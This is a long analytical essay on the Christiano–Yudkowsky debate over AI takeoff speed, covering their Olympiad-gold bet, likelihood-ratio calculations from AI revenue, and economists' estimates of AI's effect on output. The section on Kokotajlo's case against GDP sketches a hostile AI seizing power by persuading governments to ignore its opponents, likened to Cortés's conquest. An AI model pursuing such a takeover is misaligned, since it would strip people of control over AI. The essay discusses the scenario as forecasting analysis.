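One reader thought even this gave the winner far too much credit, given how little time either man had spent on the question. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to change one's mind much, but he was uneasy about holding the more unusual position. A reader who sided with Yudkowsky believed that most people working in deep learning would put the probability above 16%. If so, a win for Yudkowsky would show little about his particular theory.

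By April 2024 an AI system had solved 27 of 30 past Olympiad geometry problems, slightly more than the average gold medallist. In July Google DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard. Christiano had put the chance of bronze or silver at perhaps 20% and had said in advance that neither result would change his views.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores on the International Math Olympiad. One reader doubted that OpenAI's result met the exact terms, which had been loosely worded from the start. In a comment on the Manifold prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano explained that he and Yudkowsky had at first talked about the end of 2025. When setting the terms, he had used the Grand Challenge's stricter definition, and Yudkowsky had offered no other. The market still resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed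 the result, according to a comment under the original post.

Christiano had said in advance that if he lost, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports a similar starting figure for hard takeoff, one in three. Going from 30% to 50% moves the odds from 3:7 to 1:1, a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. He reasoned that a gold medal so soon would suggest that takeoff depends on social facts and engineering effort rather than on gradual increases in model size.

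He also said he would change his view in the same direction, but by less, if an AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems. That is what happened, as both winning systems solved five problems and failed on the sixth, a combinatorics problem.

In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems solved problem 6 but failed on problem 3. Christiano's definition counted problem 3 as the hardest if it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, as was the case that year. He therefore lost on gold but won on the hardest problem, and under his own rule his new probability of a hard takeoff is between 30% and 50%.

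That is still a big change for a bet with so little connection to the main dispute. Christiano called it a brute test of an intuition about a field he had never worked in. Few companies had invested in theorem proving, so the bet couldn't show whether progress is smooth where many people compete. There was also hardly any past trend to extend.

The way the systems won makes the result harder to interpret. They were general language models that wrote proofs in ordinary language, and they came from the most heavily funded part of the AI industry. A gradualist can argue that their ability reflected that investment. But neither man had expected success to come this way, and the general systems far exceeded what Christiano thought specialised provers could do.

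### Why Olympiad gold and output growth became a pair

Yudkowsky offered two rough early signs of whose view was right. Huge increases in output would favor Christiano's view, and quick success at the Olympiad would favor Yudkowsky's. He called this a pretty bare portfolio of predictions.

The pairing follows from his view that regulation and slow adoption would keep AI from raising output much. Proving a theorem doesn't require regulatory approval or wide adoption. He was more optimistic than Christiano about theorem proving because he saw it as a source of amazing demonstrations that made no money.

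AI has reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad, but rapid economic growth has not followed, and world growth is still near 3%. These results don't clearly favor Yudkowsky, because the two forecasts had very different deadlines. The Olympiad forecast had a 2025 deadline, and Christiano never expected rapid growth by then. He said in the same thread that a gold medal could come well before AI had a massive economic effect.

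Yudkowsky also listed three things that seemed more likely if Christiano's view was right than if his own was: a doubling of world output in four years, $10 trillion spent on training one model, and ordinary good programmers earning $10 million a year. Christiano accepted only the first as a fair test. He never expected many programmers to earn that much, and he thought people would face the danger of misaligned AI before anyone spent $10 trillion on one model.

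In reply, Christiano offered a bet on growth, with the numbers given under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave a 25% chance that automation would push real growth above 10% a year for four consecutive years before 2045. Four years at exactly 10% would raise output by 46%, less than half the increase needed to double it. Yudkowsky would win once events had clearly moved too fast for those four years to happen, for example if output grew 50% in a year after growing less than 10% the year before. Christiano admitted that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was ending.

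### Forecasts too vague to score

Christiano predicted that AI would gradually produce more value in many industries, but he didn't say which industries, how much value or by when. He also predicted much larger datasets of human behaviour, without saying how large. Both predictions seem right, but it is hard to describe a commercially successful AI industry that wouldn't fit them.

Christiano was also confident that almost all AI profits would come from areas that had made almost as much profit in recent years. Whether he was right depends on how broadly an area is defined. Software was already enormously profitable in 2021, but there were no chatbots that anyone would pay $20 a month for. Yudkowsky saw this problem and went through replies Christiano might make. For instance, if translation suddenly earned a lot, Christiano could say that Google must have expected that much value from it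 all along.

The record of Yudkowsky's forecasts has more gaps. He "wouldn't be especially surprised" by companion chatbots or translation jumping into new uses, and he expected people to have built a bunch of neat stuff by 2031, but neither statement implies a probability.

Christiano asked for numerical forecasts on many small questions, but he and Yudkowsky never agreed on a list. If Yudkowsky had given each of five independent, surprising events a 20% chance, Christiano had given each 5%, and none had happened, the evidence would have favoured Christiano by (0.95/0.80)⁵, or about 2.4 to 1. That is slightly more than the 2 to 1 that Yudkowsky gained from the Olympiad.

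## How far should AI revenue change the odds between the two views?

AI revenue should shift most people's odds towards the gradualist view, but probably by no more than a factor of two or three. In 2023, Christiano proposed a way to calculate this shift. The industry then earned about a hundredth of what it reportedly earns now. The result depends mostly on how much revenue the discontinuity view implied AI would earn before the jump, and people disagree about that.

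### Christiano's calculation

Christiano suggested comparing the two views by how much money general AI systems make before growth becomes explosive. Gradualists expect tens of trillions of dollars a year by then. The discontinuity view expects less, but Christiano didn't know how much less. He guessed between $10 million a year, for a jump that starts with ten people in a basement, and $10 trillion, a bit short of the gradualist figure.

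The range covers six factors of ten, and Christiano gave each an equal share of the probability (a log-uniform distribution). On this assumption, a jump is as likely to come while revenue is between $10 million and $100 million as while it is between $1 trillion and $10 trillion.

Every time revenue grows tenfold without a jump, another sixth of that probability turns out to have been on something that didn't happen. At $1 billion, two sixths have gone. The discontinuity view therefore gave revenue a 2/3 chance of getting that far, whereas gradualists were practically certain that it would. The likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 2/3, or 3/2, in the gradualists' favour. At $100 billion only a third of the range remains, and the ratio is 3. For a range from B to T and present revenue R, the formula is:

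likelihood ratio = log(T/B) / log(T/R)

The highest reported run rates for OpenAI and Anthropic total about $135 billion a year, which makes the ratio 6/1.87, or about 3.2. Christiano also offered to raise the top of the range to $100 trillion, roughly world output, to be more generous to the other side. That makes the ratio 7/2.87, or about 2.4.

Suppose someone began with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of a jump, a probability of 80%:

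| Yearly AI revenue, with no jump yet | Ratio if the range ends at $10 trillion | New chance of a jump | Ratio if it ends at $100 trillion | New chance of a jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1.5 | 73% | 1.4 | 74% |
| $10 billion | 2 | 67% | 1.75 | 70% |
| $100 billion | 3 | 57% | 2.3 | 63% |
| $135 billion | 3.2 | 55% | 2.4 | 62% |
| $1 trillion | 6 | 40% | 3.5 | 53% |

Each ratio is cumulative from the start, so multiplying them together would be a mistake. Someone who already updated by 3/2 in 2023, when Christiano guessed that revenue was about $1 billion, would now update by only a further factor of about 2.1. Someone who started at the one in three that *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports for Christiano, and had counted none of this evidence, would drop to about 14%.

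Uncertainty about the revenue figures barely affects the ratio. Using the lower of the two reports about OpenAI, the total is $105 billion and the ratio is 3.0. If the true total were only half of $135 billion, the ratio would still be 2.8.

### The choice of range

The shape of the distribution matters far more. If Christiano had spread the probability evenly over dollars instead of factors of ten, $135 billion would cover just over 1% of the range and the ratio would be 1.01.

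The best reason for using factors of ten is that a growing industry spends about the same time in each one. If revenue triples every year, a tenfold rise always takes about 2.1 years, whether it starts from $10 million or $1 trillion. Christiano's assumption then means that a jump is equally likely at any time over about twelve and a half years. This is a reasonable guess for someone with no idea when the jump will come, but it poorly describes the beliefs of someone with a definite view.

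If someone put all the probability between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, the likelihood ratio today would be 1, and revenue so far would not be evidence for either view. But this would only delay the shift and make it steeper. With the probability spread evenly on a log scale across that range, the ratio would reach 2 at about $3.2 trillion and 10 at about $7.9 trillion. At the tripling rate, revenue would reach $3.2 trillion about a year after passing $1 trillion, and $7.9 trillion less than a year after that.

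Christiano asked why anyone would be so confident about that range. One commenter answered that people who divide cognition into weak and strong kinds first ask what weak cognition can do, and only then estimate what it might earn. Impressive revenue would not change their minds if the AI earning it did only things they thought weak cognition could do.

Christiano replied that these people had generally been surprised by what language models could do, and that their concrete forecasts had failed. He thought this should make them doubt the division itself.

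### Does the discontinuity view predict revenue at all?

Byrnes objected to the whole procedure. He doesn't regard language models as precursors of AGI, so in his view Christiano was asking how much money unrelated software would make. Christiano had noticed that the discontinuity view implies no answer, but had then used a log-uniform distribution as if it were the view's prediction.

Byrnes compared this to testing the conservation of energy by measuring the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. The law does not determine the half-life, so it would be wrong to claim that it implicitly predicts a value between a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second) and the lifetime of the universe, with equal probability for each factor of ten.

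The numbers make his point stronger. On a logarithmic scale, one year is about 69% of the way from a femtosecond to the present age of the universe, a range of nearly 33 factors of ten. By Christiano's procedure, discovering that tritium has a half-life of more than a year would favour any rival theory that had predicted it over the conservation of energy by about 3.2 to 1. Current AI revenue gives the same ratio, yet nobody would be less confident in the conservation of energy because of tritium.

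A physicist would work out the half-life from other knowledge of nuclear physics. Byrnes said he would likewise estimate the revenue of language models from what they do now, what he expects them to do later and how large the markets are. If the estimate turned out wrong, he would revise those beliefs but not his belief in a fast takeoff.

Christiano returned to his point that a jump has to come before other AI transforms the world. Earlier AI must therefore stay below some level, such as $10 trillion of impact, and some amount of revenue has to count against the discontinuity view. He allowed that the whole shift in the odds might come between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. He also said he would keep judging a view by what he understood it to imply, whether or not its defenders stated any predictions.

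Christiano is right that the discontinuity view sets an upper limit. But a limit of $10 trillion doesn't determine the chance of revenue reaching $135 billion, which depends on a person's other beliefs about the AI now on sale. Byrnes thought language models might matter as much as the internet, so he presumably gave $135 billion a good chance, and for him the ratio is close to 1. The ratio should be higher for someone who expected early AI to be weak.

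The evidence can therefore change which version of the discontinuity view is most plausible more than it changes the odds of a jump. Imagine a person who gives 20% to the gradualist view, 40% to a jump after weak early AI, and 40% to a jump after useful early AI. Suppose present revenue was certain on the gradualist view, 10% likely if early AI is weak and 90% likely if it is useful:

| View | Before | After |
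|---|---|---|
| Gradualist | 20% | 33% |
| Jump after weak early AI | 40% | 7% |
| Jump after useful early AI | 40% | 60% |

The chance of a jump after weak early AI falls by five sixths, but the overall chance of a jump falls only from 80% to 67%, a likelihood ratio of 2. The 10% and 90% are only illustrative, but a person would get a much larger overall shift only if they were very sure that Yudkowsky's side expected weak early AI.

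Byrnes also thought the lower part of Christiano's range had never been in doubt. The translation industry was supposedly worth $60 billion a year, and tourists were already using Babel Fish, a free translation website, in the 1990s, even though it was bad. He thought it would have been very unreasonable to predict that AI short of AGI would never earn $1 billion a year. Christiano's theory led to the easy prediction that it would, and to the controversial prediction that AI would earn more than $100 trillion. Byrnes thought only the second was worth testing. He admitted he was speculating about what people would have found obvious.

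If the range starts at $1 billion, the ratio at $135 billion drops from 3.2 to 2.1. If the range starts at $60 billion, because everyone should have expected AI to take over translation, the ratio drops to 1.2. A $60 billion starting point is too high, since AI that takes over an industry usually makes its products cheaper and earns less than the industry did.

In 2023 Byrnes could also dismiss AI revenue as tiny compared with an information technology industry worth over $1 trillion a year. He joked that even corporate support contracts for Linux brought in far more, and was mostly surprised that the number was so low. Christiano thought $1 billion a year was a reasonable indicator of how general and widespread automation had become, and he cared about tracking its growth. Revenue of $135 billion is more than twice Byrnes's figure for the translation industry, so that comparison no longer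 makes AI revenue look small.

### How much a factor of three is worth

The commenter who defended the division between weak and strong cognition accepted that the success of language models shifted the odds towards Christiano's view by about two bits, or a factor of four, but didn't see why Christiano would criticise Yudkowsky over it. Someone who was 99.9% sure of a jump would still be 99.6% sure after that update, and would look to others as if they hadn't reacted at all. The commenter had some sympathy for the complaint that Yudkowsky was initially overconfident, but thought it unfair to accuse him of ignoring evidence.

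That factor of four came from Christiano's answer to a different question, which was how likely deep learning, the method behind language models, was to transform the world soon. He considered rapid growth in revenue and investment practically necessary for that to happen, and thought a 25% chance of such growth was generous if it wasn't going to happen. His own estimate of the chance of transformation had risen from 25% to 50%, a factor of three in the odds. But a person can accept all of this and still expect a jump, because a language model that suddenly became superintelligent would also be deep learning transforming the world. The factor of four therefore shouldn't carry over to takeoff speed.

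Christiano said that even a factor of two matters, since it is about as much evidence as one normally gets for choosing between realistic views of a messy subject. Ten factors of two would bring someone from 99.9% down to 50%, so a confident person can't keep ignoring a couple of them every few years. He added that Yudkowsky was endlessly condescending towards people who had given only a 50% chance that the response to covid would be as inept as it was, even though they had lost a factor of two at most.

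He didn't mind if people still found a fast takeoff more plausible, but it bothered him that they neither acknowledged the evidence nor stated the view in a way that let anyone learn from it. The complaint seems fair, though in 2021 Yudkowsky had given some idea of what would surprise him, including growth of 10% in a single year.

But ten factors of two multiply to about 1,000 only if they come from separate evidence. Revenue and investment are linked, because AI companies raise money on growing sales and spend it on models they hope will sell even better. Someone who replied to Byrnes in 2025 thought massive investment favoured a slower takeoff by something like 2 to 1. Multiplying this by the full 3.2 from revenue would count much of the same evidence twice.

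### Has AGI just not arrived yet?

Another commenter restated Christiano's argument without dollar figures. Yudkowsky thought AGI might have happened by now, and Christiano didn't. It hasn't happened, so the odds move from Yudkowsky towards Christiano by about 1.5. The commenter accepted this but pointed out that the odds move just as far towards people who think AGI is impossible.

Suppose a person gives 60% to a jump, 20% to the gradualist view and 20% to AI never transforming the world. If AI revenue favours each of the other two views over a jump by 3.2 to 1, the chance of a jump falls to 32% and each of the others rises to 34%. The gradualist view is still no more likely than AI never transforming the world, because an industry of $135 billion a year fits both equally well.

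Christiano wasn't sure what "by now" meant. He had given transformative AI by 2023 about a 5% chance in 2010 and about 2% in 2018, and he doubted that Yudkowsky's dates were very different. He accepted the restatement if "now" meant when AI was earning about $1 billion a year. He thought it was equivalent to saying that Yudkowsky expected weak AI to have little impact.

Updating on time and updating on revenue are equivalent only if revenue grows at the expected pace. Someone who expects a jump because time is short might give it a 10% chance each year. On that view, three years without a jump have a probability of 0.9³, or 73%, which shifts the odds against the view by a factor of 1.4. If revenue grows from $1 billion to $135 billion over the same three years, Christiano's calculation shifts them by a factor of 2.1. The faster revenue grows, the more his method overstates the evidence against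 someone whose prediction was based on dates.

### Why the evidence runs one way

One objection to using revenue as evidence is that it can keep lowering the chance of a jump but can't raise it until a jump happens. Christiano raised this objection himself and answered it with an example. Alice thinks the world will end at time 1, and Bob thinks it will end at a random moment between time 0 and time 1. Bob's view becomes less likely the longer the world goes on, and only the end of the world could count in its favour.

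This may seem unfair, but the probabilities balance. Take the person in the first table whose chance of a jump has fallen to 57% at $100 billion. Two factors of ten remain before $10 trillion, so the jump is equally likely to come in either of them. There is a 29% chance that it comes before $1 trillion, and the person then becomes certain of it. There is a 71% chance that it doesn't, and the estimate falls to 40%. The average outcome is:

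0.29 × 100% + 0.71 × 40% ≈ 57%

Someone who updates on AI revenue should expect many small drops in their confidence in the discontinuity view and possibly one large rise, which average out to no change. The argument therefore isn't biased against that view. It is still very inconvenient for the view's defenders, because if they are right about the danger, the evidence in their favour will arrive too late to be useful.

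Other evidence can point towards an earlier jump. The Mathematical Olympiad bet did, and under Christiano's rule an outright loss would have shifted the odds that way by a factor of about 2.3. Applying that full factor against the 3.2 from revenue would have left a net shift towards the gradualist view of only about 1.4. The way revenue grows can also count for a jump. A product that went from almost nothing to $100 billion a year in a few months would cover most of Christiano's range, but it would also badly surprise anyone who expected smooth growth.

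### Is revenue the right thing to measure?

In *the tables have turned on ai sceptics*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one writer asks what AI revenue shows, since narrow AI might also make a lot of money. The writer adds that we can't use a trend to predict the future without some explanation of what causes it. For example, if we extended the trend of an accelerating car, we would eventually predict that it will exceed the speed of light.

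Christiano's calculation uses only revenue already earned, so it doesn't require the trend to continue, but the result depends on which systems count. He included only large, general deep learning systems, whose economic value he thought should more than double when their computing power doubles. He was fairly confident that language models fit this description better than earlier AI did, but acknowledged that this was debatable. Under a looser definition that included the software that selects online advertisements, AI revenue would have passed $100 billion years before ChatGPT was released.

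Even if everyone agrees on which systems to count, competition can make revenue understate their value. Yudkowsky and Christiano had already discussed how a very useful product, such as machine translation, might earn its makers very little. If AI is now worth ten times what customers pay for it, its impact is $1.35 trillion a year and the ratio in Christiano's calculation rises from 3.2 to 6.9. Nobody knows the true multiple, and a business that buys AI because its managers are afraid of falling behind may get less value than it pays for.

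Accounting can also change total reported AI revenue even when AI does the same work. Suppose a laboratory sells $1 billion of access to its model to a company that makes a coding tool, and the company charges programmers $1.5 billion. Together they report $2.5 billion in revenue. If they merge, they report $1.5 billion, although programmers get the same tool at the same price. A technology company that uses its own model to improve its own products may report no AI revenue at all.

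Christiano suggested that cost might be a more reliable measure for this reason, especially if large technology companies use most of what AI produces in their own work. He thought investors competing to buy computing power would fit the gradualist view particularly well. With the $725 billion of capital spending that four companies planned for 2026, the ratio would be 5.3, and someone who began at 80% would fall to 43%.

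This is too high, since not all of that spending is for AI. Cost is also a less reliable sign of demand than revenue, because companies build data centres before they know whether customers will want what the data centres produce.

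## Does AI's small effect on total output favour the discontinuity view?

AI's small effect on total output slightly supports the discontinuity view. This evidence matters most to people who expect very powerful AI within about five years, because hardly any time would remain for the early growth that gradualists predict. People who expect it later have less reason to change their minds, since output would also look ordinary in 2026 if takeoff were gradual.

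### Capable AI in an ordinary economy

In a 2026 exchange on LessWrong, one writer called events so far a win for Yudkowsky's picture over Christiano's. Any business or individual can buy a reasonably priced AI that writes software, but the writer thought that many people in 2021, if shown such a tool, would have expected it to change far more than it has. The slogan for this was "nothing ever happens", meaning nothing before superintelligence. On this view, life might feel normal to most people until it changes very suddenly.

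Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also finds the gap strange. He wrote in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that he and other people who work in AI can't reconcile what the technology does with an economy that stays normal. Clark takes this as a sign that the economy will change, whereas the LessWrong writer expects the economy to look normal for as long as anyone can still prepare.

Some safety researchers plan to do their most critical work late, with help from earlier AI and in a world that it has changed. The writer thought these researchers should plan for a world much like today's.

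One commenter replied that the effects weren't that small, since AI companies' revenue was already about 0.4% of US GDP, was tripling every year and might soon grow faster. The commenter believed that Yudkowsky's view implied much lower revenue, and that Christiano would have guessed about right, or slightly too high, if he had known how capable AI would be. Christiano seemed to have expected AI revenue to exceed $10 trillion a year before AI could easily take over the world. The commenter doubted that figure but thought revenue would probably pass $1 trillion before then, which on a logarithmic scale would be closer to Christiano's view than to Yudkowsky's.

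The answer depends on a number Yudkowsky never gave. One trillion dollars is a tenth of Christiano's $10 trillion, so it is proportionally closer to Christiano's figure only if Yudkowsky expected less than $100 billion. The actual figure hasn't reached $1 trillion yet. At the present level of about $135 billion, it is closer to Christiano's only if Yudkowsky expected less than $1.8 billion, which is hard to believe of someone who could imagine a hundred-billion-dollar companion industry.

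The first writer answered that 0.4% of GDP is small relative to how capable the models are. If people in 2021 had learned that general, widely available models would win Olympiad gold, they would have expected to know by now whether a four-year doubling of world output was coming first.

This is a guess about how hypothetical readers would have reacted, and Christiano's statements count against it. He said in 2021 that AI could win Olympiad gold well before it had a massive economic impact, and his forecast for sales of coding tools was far too low. AI's economic effects have at least matched what he expected by 2026, and they look small only next to its capabilities, which also arrived sooner than he expected.

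AI's capabilities may also be less impressive than they look. Another commenter observed that AI's abilities have turned out more uneven than people expected, with systems that beat most humans at some things but still fall short of AGI. If the missing abilities keep AI out of most jobs, the gap between capability and impact is smaller than it seems. Impact would then jump only if those abilities arrived at about the same time.

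### Investment and productivity

Estimates of how much American economic growth comes from AI investment range from almost none to almost all of it. Gizmodo's *AI added basically zero to US economic growth last year* reports three estimates for 2025, from the Harvard economist Jason Furman, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and Goldman Sachs' chief economist, Jan Hatzius. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports estimates for 2026 from James Knightley of the bank ING and from three economists at the Federal Reserve Board.

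| Period | Estimate by | What it covers | Contribution to US growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | Furman | Investment in information processing equipment and software | 92% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | St. Louis Fed | AI-related investment | 39% |
| All of 2025 | Hatzius | AI investment | "Basically zero" |
| First quarter of 2026 | Federal Reserve Board | Software, data centres, power infrastructure and computing equipment | 0.73 of 2.1 percentage points, about 35% |
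| Year to the second quarter of 2026 | Knightley | All technology investment, before subtracting imports | 50.2% |

Imports probably explain much of the range. When an American company buys a foreign chip, the purchase raises investment, but statisticians subtract the same amount as an import, so the chip adds nothing to American output when it arrives. Net imports of computers and their parts took 0.45 percentage points off growth in the first quarter of 2026. Christiano's test uses world output, which includes the chip wherever it is made, so this subtraction doesn't affect it.

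American growth did pick up in 2026. Third-quarter output grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the first official estimate (Rainey, 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*) and 4.3% after a revision (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). In the first estimate, business investment grew at a rate of 12.7%, the fastest since 2020. But the three earlier quarters were much weaker, and output rose only about 2.2% over the whole year.

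Some AI investment may also have replaced other investment. Rainey attributes a 3.3% fall in housing investment to competition from data centres, while Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) attributes it to high mortgage rates. If Rainey is right, the boom added less to output than data-centre spending suggests.

These figures show how much companies are spending on AI. Productivity, or output per hour of work, is better evidence of what AI does for them. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) note that it has barely risen. Capital Economics, a consultancy, thinks the productivity gains are still largely to come. In *AI now key driver growth both US and China*, it estimates that AI added only 0.1% to 0.2% to output in Britain and the euro zone over the past year, since few companies there build frontier models or AI hardware.

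This delay is common with technologies that many industries can use. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Federal Reserve Board economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) describe the usual order. Capabilities improve and costs fall, then firms invest and adopt the technology, and productivity and employment change measurably only after that. Steam engines, electric motors and computers all required businesses to reorganise at considerable expense, and reorganising can lower output at first.

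Spending on AI can also grow without raising GDP because of how statisticians count output. When a law firm pays $1 million for AI and sells the same services at the same prices, the AI company's contribution to GDP rises by $1 million and the law firm's falls by $1 million. AI raises measured output only when the businesses that buy it produce more, or when people buy it for themselves.

Korinek and McKelvey tried to measure AI production directly. They estimate that spending on AI computing in the United States rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025, growing about 2.4-fold each year. Over the same period, the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance fell by about 94% a year, so each dollar bought about sixteen times as much as it had a year earlier. Multiplying the two gives:

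2.4 × 16 ≈ 39 times as much AI output each year.

Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, though he did this research in other roles. He and McKelvey acknowledge that better benchmark scores may not bring matching economic value, and that they had to assume how companies divide computing power between training and running models. The 39-fold figure mostly reflects how cheap it has become to reach a given test score. If customers had received 39 times as much benefit each year, AI's small effect on productivity would be very hard to explain.

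### Why a gradual takeoff can also look flat

The forum post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that if AI output grows exponentially from a tiny base, and much faster than the rest of the economy, it will have little effect on total output until it is almost large enough to transform the economy. The post concludes that even steady technical progress could fail Christiano's test.

Christiano answered with a simple model, in which AI can replace human workers perfectly and total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose AI output triples every year and human output grows by 3%:

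| Years until AI output equals human output | AI's share of total output | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.2% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 1.4% | 5.7% |
| 3 | 3.9% | 11% |
| 2 | 11% | 24% |
| 1 | 26% | 53% |
| 0 | 50% | 101.5% |

Output multiplies by 2.2 over the four years before AI catches up with humans, so the gradualists' prediction holds, but narrowly, because the four-year doubling ends about two months before the first one-year doubling begins.

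The top row closely resembles 2026. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts generative AI at around a thousandth of the world economy. At that size, tripling every year adds only about 0.2 percentage points to growth. This model therefore implies flat output in 2026 even if Christiano turns out to be right.

Whether takeoff counts as slow or fast by Christiano's definition depends on how quickly AI output grows. He put the dividing line at roughly a tripling each year, and it is about 3.2-fold if human output grows by 3% a year. If AI output quadruples each year, total output grows by 8%, 21% and 64% in the three years before AI output matches human output. The first one-year doubling then begins before any four-year doubling is complete, so the takeoff is fast.

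AI revenue is already growing faster than that. You and Bye calculate that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic more than quadrupled in 2025 and grew by a factor of 3.5 in the first eight months of 2026. A bigger AI industry counts in favour of the gradualists in Christiano's calculation from revenue, but if the industry keeps growing this fast, they would lose his test of output.

But losing that way would hardly vindicate Yudkowsky, because he expected output to stay on its old trend until the end. Growth of 21% and then 64% would count as a fast takeoff but still contradict his prediction.

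Christiano has come to think this kind of near miss is more likely. In 2018 he gave a 30% chance that a one-year doubling would come first, and in his reply to the post he raised it to between 40% and 50%. Nearly all of the increase came from cases close to the boundary. He gave less than 10% to more extreme scenarios in which AI skips almost all the intermediate stages of progress.

The model leaves out several things that would slow takeoff down. Companies can't build data centres and factories as fast as they can copy software. Doubling the number of AI researchers won't double research output while experiments still need scarce chips. Investment can't keep multiplying forever. Christiano thought the most important missing factor might be complementarity, meaning humans and AIs produce more together than they would separately. If an AI can handle only short tasks, people can still plan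 the project and hand out the pieces, so output rises years before AI could do the whole job. He gave perhaps a 30% chance that this effect alone would make takeoff clearly slow.

A commenter on the post thought complementarity was low enough to ignore because of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job nobody can speed up limits how much faster the whole job can get. Suppose AI does half the steps in a job instantly and for free. The worker can then finish at most twice as much. The limit is ten times as much if AI does 90% of the steps, and a hundred times if it does 99%. Going from 0% to 90% therefore adds only a tenth as much output as going from 90% to 99%. If most work is like this, output will stay fairly flat until AI needs almost no help.

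Christiano also mentioned two factors that could make takeoff faster. AI companies may use most of their AI for further AI research, which adds little to current output but speeds up the next generation. Extra AI workers are also worth little now, but each could become worth much more as they improve. He thought the biggest uncertainty was how much revenue AI would earn before it transformed the world. Revenue of tens of trillions of dollars would very likely mean a slow takeoff. If revenue reached only tens or hundreds of billions, the result would depend heavily on how one valued speculative investments in AGI.

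### How soon is too soon?

The same model links the speed of takeoff to its date. If AI output is now a thousandth of human output, it has to grow a thousandfold to catch up. Growth at the 3.2-fold limit would take:

log 1,000 / log 3.2 ≈ 6 years.

If AI matches human output before about 2032, takeoff will be fast by Christiano's test. This calculation uses AI companies' revenue as a measure of AI's output, which may be badly wrong. If AI already adds ten times as much output as these companies earn, its output needs to grow only a hundredfold to match human output, and it could do so in four years without takeoff counting as fast.

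Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, noticed the conflict before the boom. He argued that if human-level AI arrived in 2030, Christiano's view implied that the world economy would double between 2025 and 2028 and would probably already be accelerating. Christiano apparently agreed that AGI within ten years would probably mean a fast takeoff. Kokotajlo said that the conflict mostly made Christiano and Cotra doubt that AGI was so close, whereas it mostly made him doubt that takeoff would be slow.

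Both responses are reasonable, and which one makes sense depends on a person's other beliefs. Suppose someone is 60% confident in a gradual takeoff and thinks AGI is equally likely to come within five years or later. Suppose also, for illustration, that output as flat as today's had a 30% chance if AGI is near and takeoff is gradual, and was certain otherwise. Seeing flat output would then lower their confidence in a gradual takeoff from 60% to 49%. If they had been sure that AGI was less than five years away, it would fall to 31%.

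The writer on LessWrong has a point, because progress in AI since 2021 has made many people expect AGI sooner. Someone who already thinks takeoff has begun should probably call it fast, as a commenter in another discussion observed, because earlier AI hasn't yet transformed the world as Christiano expected. But the argument depends on short timelines, which AI's small effect on output can't establish.

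A comment under *Heretical thoughts on AI*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, also objects that if AI has little economic impact, we should expect a slow takeoff without economic effects instead of one with them. A weak economic effect doesn't show that AI's capabilities will jump. The objection is correct about capabilities, but it doesn't rescue Christiano's test, which is about output.

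### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

Kokotajlo thinks both sides should stop using output to measure takeoff. He cares most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger from AI. He thinks this point will probably come before economic growth speeds up, though he calls his arguments inconclusive.

AI's small effect on total output might favour the discontinuity view, partly because of price. An AI that costs $1 million a day to run is too expensive to replace office workers, but it could be worth the price to a political faction that wants to win power. Taking power may also require much less than raising world output, which requires new products, robots and factories, and new firms that can compete with established ones. Kokotajlo points out that Cortés took two years to conquer Mexico, and that a hostile AI might only have to persuade governments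 to keep ignoring its few opponents.

Rival states might also keep their best AI secret instead of selling it. Or AI could speed up research so much that a dangerous system appears before companies have finished building the factories for its predecessors. In each case, output could look normal when it was already too late to act.

Kokotajlo also used European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output didn't accelerate strongly until around 1850. Christiano replied that growth had already become unusual in the countries that mattered. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, which was already fast by historical standards, and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Kokotajlo accepted that output in the most advanced countries was a better measure than world output, and that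 the history supported his view less than he had thought. Early conquests by AI might therefore show up in the output of one or two countries before they affected the world total.

In a private conversation that Kokotajlo reported, Christiano also argued that AI products would take much less time to develop than earlier technologies, so people could use a new system to speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one arrived. Kokotajlo found this helpful but still expected the point of no return to come first.

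Events since then partly support Christiano. You and Bye suggest that coding agents became good enough around the end of 2025, and Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. Customers can clearly adopt a new AI product within months. But selling quickly to programmers is much easier than speeding up growth across the whole economy, which AI has not yet done.

If Kokotajlo is right, flat output isn't evidence for a jump either, because a slow takeoff could also leave output unchanged for years if companies were slow to adopt AI.

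### The doubling test is still open

Christiano's boldest prediction, that world output will double over four years before it first doubles in a single year, hasn't been tested yet because neither has happened. Output has so far stayed on trend, as Yudkowsky predicted, but Christiano expected roughly the same for these years.

The test can't produce an early result. If the IMF's growth forecasts of 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027 are right, world output would have to grow by about 37% in both 2028 and 2029 to double in the four years to the end of 2029.

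Smaller changes would provide evidence sooner. In the tripling model, world growth passes 5% once AI accounts for between 1% and 2% of output, which is more than ten times its present share. If AI reached that size and growth was still 3%, Christiano would have to explain why AI's extra output had not raised growth. Growth of 10% in a year would count heavily against Yudkowsky's view.

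## Does useful AI without self-improvement refute the view or postpone its test?

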